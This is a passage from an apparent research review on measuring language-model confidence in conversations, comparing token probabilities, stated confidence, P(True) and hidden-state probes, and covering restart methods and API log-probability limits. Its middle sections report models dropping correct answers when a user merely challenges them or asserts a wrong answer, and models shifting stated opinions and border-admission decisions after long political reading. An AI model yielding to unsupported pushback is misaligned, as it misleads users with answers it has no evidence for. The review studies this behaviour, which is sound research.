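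P(Sufficient) fell after the uninformative turn in seven of the eight combinations of model and game, even though the earlier clues were still in the conversation and the evidence for the answer was as strong as before. Zhang, Yang and colleagues regard this fall as a strength because the score penalises useless turns. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, propose the more natural standard that unrelated text should leave uncertainty about the same when the answer hasn't changed. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B's drop from 14.3% to 3.0% is an error. In log-odds, calculated from these averages, the drop is 1.7, twice the size of the rise after a real clue.

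The model also guessed again in each condition, so part of any change could come from a different answer.

The result for Qwen2.5 72B is harder to explain, because its P(Sufficient) had the highest tau in the city game but fell by 13.0 points after a real clue, slightly more than after an uninformative one. Tau ignores the size of changes, so a few large falls could have lowered the average despite many small rises. The turns compared may also not have been typical of the whole game. Either way, a high tau doesn't guarantee that useful information raises the score by any particular amount.

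### The same clues in one summary

Another comparison kept the information but removed the turns by having a language model condense the clues so far into a sentence or two, from which the tested model then answered. Accuracy changed little, going from 33.9% to 32.3% for Llama 3.1 70B in the object game, for example. But the same model's average P(Sufficient) fell from 34.8% to 15.3%, and Qwen2.5 7B's fell from 63.1% to 13.2%. P(True) could also change sharply, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 80.7% to 51.6% in the city game.

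A summary can lose details, but a serious loss should have lowered accuracy too. More likely, both scores depend on the format of the conversation. A researcher who compared a long chat with its summary could therefore measure a large change in confidence unrelated to the evidence.

An appendix reports that summaries improved the calibration of P(Sufficient) in larger models and worsened it in smaller ones. However, the labels for the Llama 8B and 70B models appear to be swapped. The InfoECE values listed for the 70B model in dialogue (40.3% in the object game and 34.7% in the city game) nearly match the main results for the 8B model (41.1% and 35.2%). If so, summaries improved calibration in the 8B model and worsened it in the 70B model, and the effect of size is no longer consistent.

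### Irrelevant text

Longer input doesn't always go with higher confidence. *GreekMMLU* (2026) found almost no correlation between the length of an exam question and a model's confidence in its answer, including for Llama 3.1 70B. But it compared different questions, whereas a conversation adds text to the same question. When *URAG* (2026) added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved by a search, most systems became less accurate and less certain on two of three tasks. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant passages from the same field as the question disturbed confidence more than passages from a completely different field.

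In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) instead observed a rise in confidence. They took Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens, and asked the model how confident it was in the partial solution. The model gave the highest possible rating to 62.0% of the solutions when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90.4% of the same solutions when about 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare came before the problem. These ratings are stated confidences, so token probabilities might have responded differently.

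Added text can also raise the probability of an answer just by containing it. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, placed a related fact, an unrelated fact or a single random word before a factual question. In GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters, words from the added text became more probable as answers, often by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. The starting probabilities were typically between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the model's answer need not change. But an increase from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds 4.6 to an answer's log-odds, and a researcher who follows the log-odds of an unlikely answer could easily mistake that increase for persuasion.

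### Restarting when entropy jumps

If a model becomes uncertain because a conversation has gone wrong, software could detect the uncertainty and start again. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) computes the mean token entropy of each reply and subtracts the value for the previous reply. When the increase exceeds a threshold, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far, without its own replies, as one prompt. It answers this prompt in an empty conversation, which continues from there.

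The experiments tested Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 on tasks such as writing code and solving math word problems, with the instructions split over several turns. GPT-4o-mini's average score was 44.3 in an ordinary conversation, 71.8 with restarts and 73.8 when the user gave all the instructions at once. Across models and tasks, restarts improved scores by an average of 56.6% over ordinary conversations.

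Restarts probably don't account for all of this. Khalid and colleagues took the scores for ordinary conversations from earlier work by Laban and colleagues instead of rerunning them. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 messages, and tasks averaged about six messages, which gives roughly 12 restarts per 100 tasks. Even if every restart had turned a score of 0 into 100, the average would have risen by only about 12 points, but the reported rise was 24.2 points, from 51.4 to 75.6. Unless restarts were concentrated in a way the average doesn't show, some other difference between the two sets of runs must have contributed.

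A fairer test of entropy compared different ways of timing the restarts, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On a task that required calls to external software, entropy-based restarts raised accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 for restarts at fixed intervals and 4.5 for random ones. The entropy method also used the fewest restarts on that task. On database queries, it gained 40.0 points compared with 26.1 for fixed intervals, but it used 96 restarts compared with 44. The results suggest that entropy helps time restarts, at least in this model, but they don't show how often a jump in entropy comes before a wrong answer.

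Khalid and colleagues also checked whether entropy simply tracked reply length. In Phi-4, changes in entropy and changes in reply length were almost uncorrelated (rank correlation −0.01). This rules out reply length as the explanation, but not the conversation's total length. For the GPT models, the software returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so their entropy values are approximate.

### Opinions after long reading

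The text that accumulates in a conversation can also come from the model's own work. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, six models answered 51 survey questions before and after reading political texts of up to 80,000 words or researching them on the web. Although the paper writes belief as a probability, it measures shifts from written answers, not token probabilities. In its printed example, the model gives a reason and then chooses a letter, and the researchers compare the letters.

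| Model | Answers changed after reading | Answers changed after research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Some of these answers might have changed if the researchers had just asked again. The direction of the changes gives a rough check, because random changes should partly cancel. GPT-5's answers became more conservative by a net 7.2 points after conservative texts and more progressive by a net 1.4 points after progressive ones. Both are well below 13.5%, which suggests that many changes did cancel. But GPT-5 gave conservative answers to only 21.6% of the questions at the start, so it had less room to move in the progressive direction.

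Actions changed as well. In one test, the model decided whether to admit an applicant at a border checkpoint, and another model judged which view on immigration the decision implied. After web research, GPT-5's stated opinions changed on 1.7% of questions, but its actions changed in 9.9% of cases.

To test whether specific information caused the shifts, the researchers hid the sentences most similar to each survey topic. In this smaller experiment, Grok 4 changed 90.0% of its answers when given conservative texts, both with the full text and with 200 sentences hidden. They conclude that the general framing of the text matters more than its statements about the topic. But a long political book can convey its position on gun control through hundreds of sentences about other subjects, so the remaining text is still evidence of what its author would say.

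As the researchers increased the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, conservative texts generally produced more changes. Progressive texts produced changes early or not at all. A longer excerpt also contains more arguments, so these results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. Having the models read a cookbook of the same length would help separate the two.

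## Whether token probabilities, stated confidence and hidden-state probes agree

Researchers often treat option probabilities, sequence likelihood, P(True), stated confidence and hidden-state probes as estimates of the same quantity, how sure the model is of its answer. If that is right, these measures should rank a model's answers in a similar order, and a message that raises one measure shouldn't lower another.

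Researchers doubted that asking a model could replace reading its probabilities before most of this work was done. Hu and Levy reached that conclusion in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023). They studied what models know about language, not how confident models are in facts, but the same problem arises with confidence because a model may be unable to report in words what its probabilities contain.

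### Differences in level and in order

Stated confidence can be much higher than token probability. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured both on the same questions for their five small models. Mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above mean token probability, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. For Gemma-3-4B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probabilities.

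Two confidence measures can give different values and still reflect the same underlying quantity, as Celsius and Fahrenheit thermometers do. It is more serious if they rank answers differently. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that average stated confidence was close to the average based on log-probabilities, but the rank correlation between the two was weak or even negative in most cases.

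*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) also found little overlap between token probabilities and stated confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in the confidence the model stated in the same run, and 8.4% in a separate run where the prompt supplied the answer.

Studies have not settled which measure is better. Kim and Kang cite one comparison from 2023 in which stated confidence did better and another from 2024 in which token probabilities did better on less common questions. Their own results show that the better measure can depend on how researchers run the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. It may be more useful to ask what each measure predicts.

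### Committing to an answer

In a three-step experiment, Kumaran compared how well a model's confidence predicts whether an answer is right and whether the model later keeps it.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records the option probability of its choice, scaled with a fitted temperature.
2. A separate prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be right. The model picks one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or gives a number from 0 to 100.
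3. Another prompt shows the question and answer again, and the model either commits, which sends the answer to an imaginary user, or abstains.

The first two prompts do not mention the choice in the third. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro and from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice with four options.

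For each measure, Kumaran calculated the AUROC for separating abstentions from commitments and subtracted the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive gap means the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts correctness. For example, Gemma 4's ten-label confidence on SimpleQA had an AUROC of 0.796 for abstention and 0.533 for correctness, a gap of 0.26.

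| Questions | Model | Stated, ten labels | Stated, 0 to 100 | Option probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 3 27B | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| SimpleQA | Gemma 4 31B | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o | +0.12 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen 3 235B | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | +0.12 | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 4 31B | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
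| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | +0.14 | +0.20 | +0.02 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 3 235B | +0.05 | +0.14 | −0.05 |

The median gap was 0.13 for the ten labels and 0.02 for the option probability. Gemma 4 answered 100 on more than 98% of the MMLU-Pro questions, so its numbers there are uninformative. The abstention prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option, so Kumaran repeated the last step without the warning. GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the pattern of gaps stayed the same.

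From these results, Kumaran concludes that calibrated log-probabilities follow correctness while stated confidence follows commitment. The ten labels and the option probability predicted abstention almost equally well in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. The labels did better in one of the remaining combinations and the option probability in the other, so the conclusion does not mean that stated confidence is the better predictor of commitment. The measures differ mainly in how well they predict correctness, where the option probability had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 and the labels 0.53 to 0.65.

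Stated confidence is not a single measure either, because the two ways of stating it disagreed with each other. For Qwen 3 235B on SimpleQA, the rank correlation between the labels and the numbers was 0.36, lower than the correlation of 0.51 between the numbers and the option probability.

### A poor estimate or a different quantity

A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. If a model commits to every answer for which it states more than 70% confidence, stated confidence predicts commitment perfectly, even if it is an estimate of correctness that is often wrong.

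To address this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that it shares with the option probability. He fitted a straight line,

$$\text{stated confidence} = \alpha + \beta \times \text{option probability} + \varepsilon$$

and kept the remainder $\varepsilon$. For the ten labels, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than guessing. Removing stated confidence from the option probability instead left a remainder that predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

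Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and would predict neither correctness nor commitment. That is true if the noise enters only when the model states its confidence, but the estimate itself could also be wrong. A model that overestimates the chance that an answer is correct might state high confidence and commit to the answer because of that error. The remainder would then predict commitment but not correctness, as it did here. The analysis shows that stated confidence and commitment share something unrelated to correctness, but that could be an error in the estimate rather than a separate readiness to commit.

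In some combinations, the remainder's AUROC for correctness fell as low as 0.40, meaning that right answers tended to have lower remainders than wrong ones. Kumaran counts this as further evidence against the noisy-estimate explanation, but the subtraction alone could produce it. If stated confidence contains little information about correctness, subtracting a multiple of the more informative option probability leaves a remainder that is lower for right answers.

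The prompts could also explain part of the overlap. The model's earlier answer is in the prompt when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to commit, but not when it first chooses an option. P(True), which Kumaran did not measure, would help separate the two explanations because it is a token probability measured with the model's answer already in the prompt.

Evidence from hidden states supports a link between stated confidence and commitment. Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations just after its answer, before the model saw the prompt about committing. One probe predicted whether the model would later commit to its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. The probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. When Kumaran added a direction specific to stated confidence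 to the activations during the decision, the model's abstention rate changed. Adding a direction specific to the option probability also changed it, so both kinds of confidence seem to affect that decision.

In models that reason before answering, stated confidence again predicted commitment better than it predicted correctness. This was true in 15 of 16 combinations of four models (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B with reasoning, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B) and four benchmarks, with a median gap of 0.16. But token probabilities lost their advantage in predicting correctness. Kumaran could compute them in seven combinations, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of those. For Qwen 3 235B on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the option probability. The finding that token probabilities follow correctness therefore applies mainly to models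 that answer immediately.

### A challenge and a supplied answer

Nobody disputed the answers in Kumaran's experiment. Tran varied the user's second message to separate the effect of challenging the model from the effect of supplying an answer, either right or wrong. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions, 119 of which the model had answered correctly at first.

| User's second message | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy afterwards |
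| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Challenge only | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Right answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Challenge and right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Challenge and wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Stating the right answer corrected most of the 81 errors, and also telling the model it was wrong made little difference. But "I think that's wrong" alone turned 71 of the 119 right answers into wrong ones. Tran's conclusion that the supplied answer changes the model's answer while the challenge does not therefore holds for correcting errors but not for causing them.

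The model gave up 77 right answers when the user simply stated a wrong one, but only 30 when the user also said that the model was mistaken. The wording of the challenge templates may have been less persuasive than a plain statement, or open disagreement may have made the model more resistant.

Supplying the right answer also helped other models correct errors. Tran tested instruction-tuned models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. In every full-size combination he retained, a challenge with the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing.

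Errors that remained after a second request were especially hard to correct without supplying the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B still gave a wrong answer to 81 questions after the user asked again. Asking a third time corrected one, and starting a new chat corrected none. The new-chat result is weak evidence, because a model that always picks the most probable token should give the same answer to the same question. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of these errors, depending on the wording.

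For each question, Tran also gave Qwen2.5-7B and three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, one sentence retrieved from a real document. Sentences that contained the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, while sentences without it corrected 2% to 12%.

Models often copied the supplied answer, and text already in a conversation becomes more probable, so an answer's token probability can rise without the model becoming more confident. On two other sets of questions, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B repeated the supplied string exactly in 70% to 91% of the answers they corrected.

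### Four measures on the same conversations

Tran measured stated confidence, sequence likelihood, P(True) and the output of a hidden-state probe for the same 200 questions. He trained the probe on first-turn answers, using the activations over each answer's tokens to predict whether the answer was right, then applied it to the second turn without retraining. The table gives the average change in each measure between the turns.

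| User's second message | Stated confidence | Sequence likelihood | Hidden-state probe | P(True) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Challenge and wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Challenge and right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

Each score measures confidence in the model's current answer, so a change in score shows a shift in position only where the answer stayed the same. Still, the first row is hard to reconcile with all three scores measuring a single quantity. Asking again provides no evidence about the question, yet stated confidence fell, sequence likelihood rose and P(True) hardly moved.

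An average change near zero can also combine large changes in opposite directions. When the user supplied the right answer, P(True) rose by 0.15 for answers that changed from wrong to right and fell by 0.41 for answers that changed from right to wrong.

The measures could still have a common source, with a separate bias added to each. For example, sequence likelihood might reflect the model's confidence plus an increase due to repetition. But a researcher who doesn't know the biases can't substitute one measure for another.

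Tran also compared how well the measures matched correctness before and after a challenge with a wrong answer, using the 195 questions on which he could read a stated confidence at both turns.

| Measure | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
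| P(True) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Before the challenge, sequence likelihood and P(True) ranked answers equally well. Afterwards, sequence likelihood's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.63, while P(True)'s stayed near 0.86. With this many questions, an AUROC of 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

P(True) kept its ranking because it fell most when the model switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one. In those cases, the model wrote the user's answer but gave it a low probability of being true. Someone looking only at sequence likelihood would have missed much of this warning.

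Stated confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after the challenge, so its lower ECE is not a real improvement. Mean stated confidence was 0.28 against an accuracy of 0.59 before the challenge, and 0.10 against 0.44 afterwards. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit, the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's stated confidence was far higher than its accuracy. Their questions were harder and their prompts were different, which suggests that whether stated confidence is too high or too low depends on the questions and prompts used.

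This evidence is narrow. Tran is the paper's only author, and most of the analysis is exploratory. He registered two hypotheses before generating any data, and the results supported neither. One was that stated confidence would rise after persuasion, but it fell. Only Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell after all four messages, however, and Phi-4's rose after all four.

When the user only asked again, sequence likelihood also rose in three of four other models (all but Mistral-7B), and P(True) stayed within 0.03 of its starting value in all four. The AUROC comparison covers one kind of message, one model and one dataset, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on P(True) to detect answers that a model has been talked into.

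### Why likelihood might rise with repetition

Tran attributes the rise in sequence likelihood to repetition. By the second turn, the model's first answer is part of the conversation, and a model can more easily predict a string that has just appeared there. Repetition would also help explain the fall in AUROC. Suppose a right answer has a likelihood of 0.90 at the first turn and a wrong one has 0.50. If repeating them raises the likelihoods to 0.97 and 0.90, the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.07, and small differences in wording can then put the wrong answer above the right one in many such pairs. Repetition could also raise the likelihood of a wrong answer that the model adopts from the user, because that answer is in the conversation too.

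None of Tran's main experiments isolates the effect of repetition, though. The second message asks for a brief answer, and Kim and Kang found that the instruction before an answer can change its likelihood greatly. The model may also treat its first answer as evidence. A direct test would score the same string in two copies of the conversation, one with the model's first answer and one with a neutral reply of the same length. Calibration error fell when Zhang, Li and colleagues scored later answers without the conversation, which fits the repetition explanation, but removing the user's pressure could also have caused the drop.

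### What a hidden-state probe detects

A probe learns whatever pattern in the activations best predicts its training labels. If that pattern is merely correlated with correctness in the training data, the correlation may not hold in a different context. Tran found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B. After the user asked again, the probe's output rose by an average of 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong. When the user supplied the right answer, it rose by 0.64 on errors that the model corrected. Tran therefore interprets the probe's output as reflecting which answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true.

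The probe's output rose on persistent errors in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but in these tests Tran ran the probe on the same questions used to train it. It separated right from wrong first-turn answers perfectly, so it had probably memorised many of the questions. If so, wrong answers would start with outputs close to 0, and almost any change in the activations could only raise them.

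On questions the probe had not seen, the average rise after asking again was still 0.32 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 for Llama-3-8B. It was 0.07 for Qwen2-7B, with an interval that included zero, and negative for Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B. The claim that the probe follows the answer the model keeps has good support in only two of the six models.

Probes can also detect when someone other than the model changes their mind. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations to detect whether one participant had persuaded another in conversations the model read but took no part in. On dialogues written by language models, the probe separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion perfectly at the second-to-last turn. On conversations in which people asked each other to donate to charity, it did best near the middle, where the listeners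 usually announced their decisions.

In one unsuccessful conversation, the probe's output dropped when the listener refused, but rose again at "Have a nice day!". The probe had partly learned to detect a friendly tone. A probe for a model's own position could have the same flaw and, for example, register a polite concession as a change of view.

### Whether the two papers conflict

Kumaran found that token probabilities predict whether an answer is correct, while Tran found that they do so much less well after pushback. The two studies agree on the first turn, where Tran's sequence likelihood predicted correctness better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.85 versus 0.56), as in Kumaran's models without reasoning. Kumaran did not measure token probabilities after a challenge, so his results don't contradict the later fall that Tran found.

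The papers also use different token probabilities. Kumaran read the probability of one label among listed options, while Tran used the token probabilities of a free-text answer. Option probabilities might be more reliable after a challenge, because every option already appears in the conversation. But repetition still affected them in the city-latitude experiment, where showing Gemma 3 12B its own first choice raised the probability of that choice.

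Both results make sense if a token probability reflects everything that makes an answer likely in context. At the first turn, this is mostly what the model learned in training about the subject of the question. After pushback, it also includes the model's earlier reply and any answer the user has supplied, either of which may be wrong. Kumaran's result therefore can't justify using sequence likelihood to judge correctness later in a conversation. Results from measures such as ECE@T also depend on which confidence score the researcher uses, so a poor result with sequence likelihood is weak evidence about how P(True) would perform.

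An experiment that combined the two designs could settle much of this. A researcher would ask multiple-choice questions, send Tran's different second messages, and record every measure and the model's decision to commit at both turns. The most informative cases would be those where the model adopts the user's wrong answer. If it states low confidence in that answer and then declines to commit to it, stated confidence would still track commitment after a challenge. If it commits despite the low confidence, the link Kumaran found would not extend to conversations with pushback.

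## Models that reason first and models whose probabilities are hidden

Such an experiment needs a model that answers without reasoning first and an interface that returns its token probabilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra as its most capable model in September 2026, but according to the company's *Changelog*, users can't turn off the model's reasoning or get its log-probabilities. Researchers can read the probabilities of open-weight models, but many of these models also reason first.

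### Why the final probability can be near 1

When a model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning it has just written. Suppose a model has to choose between A and B. If it worked through the question many times, 70% of its chains of reasoning would conclude A and 30% would conclude B. Once a chain has reached its conclusion, the matching label has a probability of 0.99. The probability that the model ends up answering A is an average over the possible chains $r$:

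$$p(A \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(A \mid x, r) = 0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.696$$

Reading the label's probability after one reasoning chain gives only $p(A \mid x, r)$, which is 0.99 or 0.01. You can't tell from either value that the model is fairly undecided. A model that answers immediately has no chain to average over, so a single run gives $p(A \mid x)$.

This makes position shifts in a single conversation very hard to interpret. Suppose an argument reduces the share of chains that conclude A from 70% to 40%, and a researcher compares one chain from before the argument with one from after it. The probability of A will stay the same in 46% of these comparisons, fall by 0.98 in 42% and rise by 0.98 in 12%. The average change, a fall of 0.29, is correct, but estimating it takes many conversations.

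Kumaran's measurements fit this account. In GPT-4o and in Qwen 3 235B without reasoning, whether an answer was right explained 13–14% of the variance in its option probability on SimpleQA, after accounting for the model's decision to commit. In reasoning models, the median share was 0.6%. Kumaran attributes the difference to a reasoning model's uncertainty being spread over the whole chain instead of concentrated in the answer token. These figures are only indirect evidence of saturation, because they don't show how close the final probabilities were to 1.

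Stated confidence may not be a good replacement for token log-probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that it was better calibrated in reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts, but *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that reasoning models were generally overconfident, especially after deeper reasoning.

### Reading probabilities within the reasoning

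A researcher can also stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, did this at successive points with two open-weight models of 32 billion parameters, s1.1-32B and a Qwen model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Because the answers were numbers, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the correct digits.

They expected the probability of the correct answer to rise gradually, but it often jumped. To locate the jump, they compared the average of the four measurements before each point with the average of the four after it, and chose the point with the largest increase. They would also find such a point in a steady climb, so the size of the increase is needed to tell whether there was a jump. A steady rise of 0.05 per step gives a difference of 0.25, while a sudden move from 0.10 to 0.95 gives 0.85.

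Both models often wrote "wait" near the jump. Before the jump, the word usually introduced a reconsideration, while after it the models were mostly rechecking an answer they had already reached. Hesitation late in the text therefore isn't necessarily doubt about the answer, and a final probability measured after the reasoning can't show how long the model was undecided.

The probability of "Wait" was somewhat informative about whether the final answer was right. In the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it averaged 25.8% at the start of a paragraph when the answer was wrong and 15.4% when the answer was right. Hwang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a measure based on such words and the model's stated confidence. But they probably compared a few groups of answers rather than individual answers, because some of their rank correlations, such as 0.90 and 0.83, are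 values that five or six data points would give.

Forcing an early answer takes little compute because each cut needs only a short extra run, but it requires access to the raw reasoning and the ability to add text to the model's reply. It measures what the model would answer if interrupted, which may be a guess. When Karmakar and Chatterjee limited Qwen-2.5-7B's replies to 256 tokens, its reasoning sometimes got stuck repeating itself. Searching the text for a conclusion recovered 76.4% of the accuracy lost to their original scorer, while forcing a letter recovered 99.9%. A forced answer therefore has a probability even when the reasoning never reached a conclusion.

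Averaging token probabilities over the reasoning requires no extra model calls if the interface returns them. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes a method that uses these averages to filter out reasoning chains, with reported gains for large models on competition mathematics. The paper also cites evidence that shorter chains are more often correct, so the averages could partly reflect chain length.

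### Sampling complete answers

The remaining method works with any chat model. The researcher copies the conversation, has the model answer $n$ times, and counts how often it gives answer $a$. If the true share is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 samples and a true share of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04. The difference between two turns combines the errors of both, so its standard error is about 0.057. A shift must therefore exceed about 0.11 to be statistically significant at the 95% level. The table gives these values for 100 samples per turn and a similar share at both turns.

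| True share | Standard error | Smallest clear shift | Standard error in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.022 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 1.01 |

Sampling is a poor way to measure log-odds near certainty. If the true share of an answer is 0.99, there is a 37% chance that all 100 samples will give that answer, and the estimated log-odds will then be infinite. The approximations in the last row are rough for the same reason.

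Reducing the sampling error for a share of 0.8 from 0.04 to 0.01 takes 1,600 samples. An average over many questions needs far fewer samples per question. With 500 questions and ten samples each, the sampling error of the average share is about 0.006. Averaging the final label probabilities instead of counting answers barely helps, because those probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the example with A and B, it would reduce the error for 100 chains from 0.046 to 0.045.

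The cost depends mostly on the length of the reasoning. Suppose each answer takes 2,000 tokens. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price of $10 per million output tokens, 100 samples for each of 500 questions at two turns would cost $2,000. GPT-6 Luna, at $0.50 per million, would cost $100.

Some methods save money by sampling answers only until they agree. This is a sensible way to choose an answer, but it biases estimates of confidence. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 80% of the time, and a researcher stops after three identical answers. The first three answers will all be the most common one 51% of the time, and the researcher will then record its share as 100%.

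The sampled share also depends on settings the researcher may not control. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature or top_p, a setting that removes the least likely tokens before sampling. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user claims that some GPT-5 models had a fixed top_p of 0.98. If so, rare answers would appear less often in the samples than the model's probabilities imply.

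Another setting controls whether a model's earlier reasoning stays in its context. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-5.6 models by default keep the available reasoning from all turns, while earlier models keep only the current turn's. Showing Gemma its earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer, so showing a model the reasoning behind its answer might do the same. Researchers need to keep this setting the same when they compare models.

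### Which interfaces return log-probabilities

OpenAI tells developers to remove all log-probability options from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, and OpenAI also lists it for GPT-6.1 Terra. Developers may therefore be able to get log-probabilities from these last three models, but only for answers given without reasoning. Such an answer may differ from the one the same model gives after reasoning, so its probability doesn't measure the model's confidence in the reasoned answer.

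A documented option may also fail in practice. In the same forum thread, one user got five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only one and gave server errors when asked for two or more. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that the list came back empty when structured output was on. Structured output forces a reply into a fixed format, so it would otherwise be a convenient way to make the model answer with a label.

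There is less public evidence about Google's Gemini models. According to a reply to Jiri_Podivin's forum question, *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Google's OpenAI-compatible interface does not support log-probabilities, though Google's own interfaces may differ. Kumaran obtained option probabilities for Gemini 3 Flash, but he works at Google DeepMind, so outside researchers may not be able to. Bhalla and Gligorić studied Anthropic's Claude models by measuring written answers, which requires no log-probabilities. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* did the same.

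Researchers can avoid these restrictions by running an open-weight model, which lets them read the probability of any token and score any answer they supply. OpenAI's Responses API can return log-probabilities only for text the model writes, so researchers can't use it to score a fixed free-text answer that the model no longer gives.

### When an option is missing from the list

Suppose an interface returns only the two most probable tokens, A at 0.90 and "The" at 0.06. B is missing, but its probability can't exceed that of the last listed token or the probability left over. If $q$ is the lowest listed probability and $S$ is the sum of the listed ones, then

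$$0 \le p(B) \le \min(q,\; 1 - S)$$

Here, B has a probability of at most 0.04, so the log-odds of A over B are at least 3.1, with no upper limit. Now suppose an argument raises B to 0.08 and lowers A to 0.88, which makes the log-odds 2.4. The argument has reduced the log-odds by at least 0.7, and possibly by 7 or more. The increase in B's probability has a much narrower range, between 0.04 and 0.08. A list of 20 tokens usually gives a tighter limit on the missing probability, but the log-odds still have no upper limit.

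If the interface always returns the probability of the sampled token, the researcher can still find B's probability by repeating the request until the model writes B. If that probability is 0.02, this takes 50 one-token requests on average. The method may fail for very rare options. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI masks the probabilities of sampled tokens that are not among the 20 most likely.

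### Asking for a probability directly

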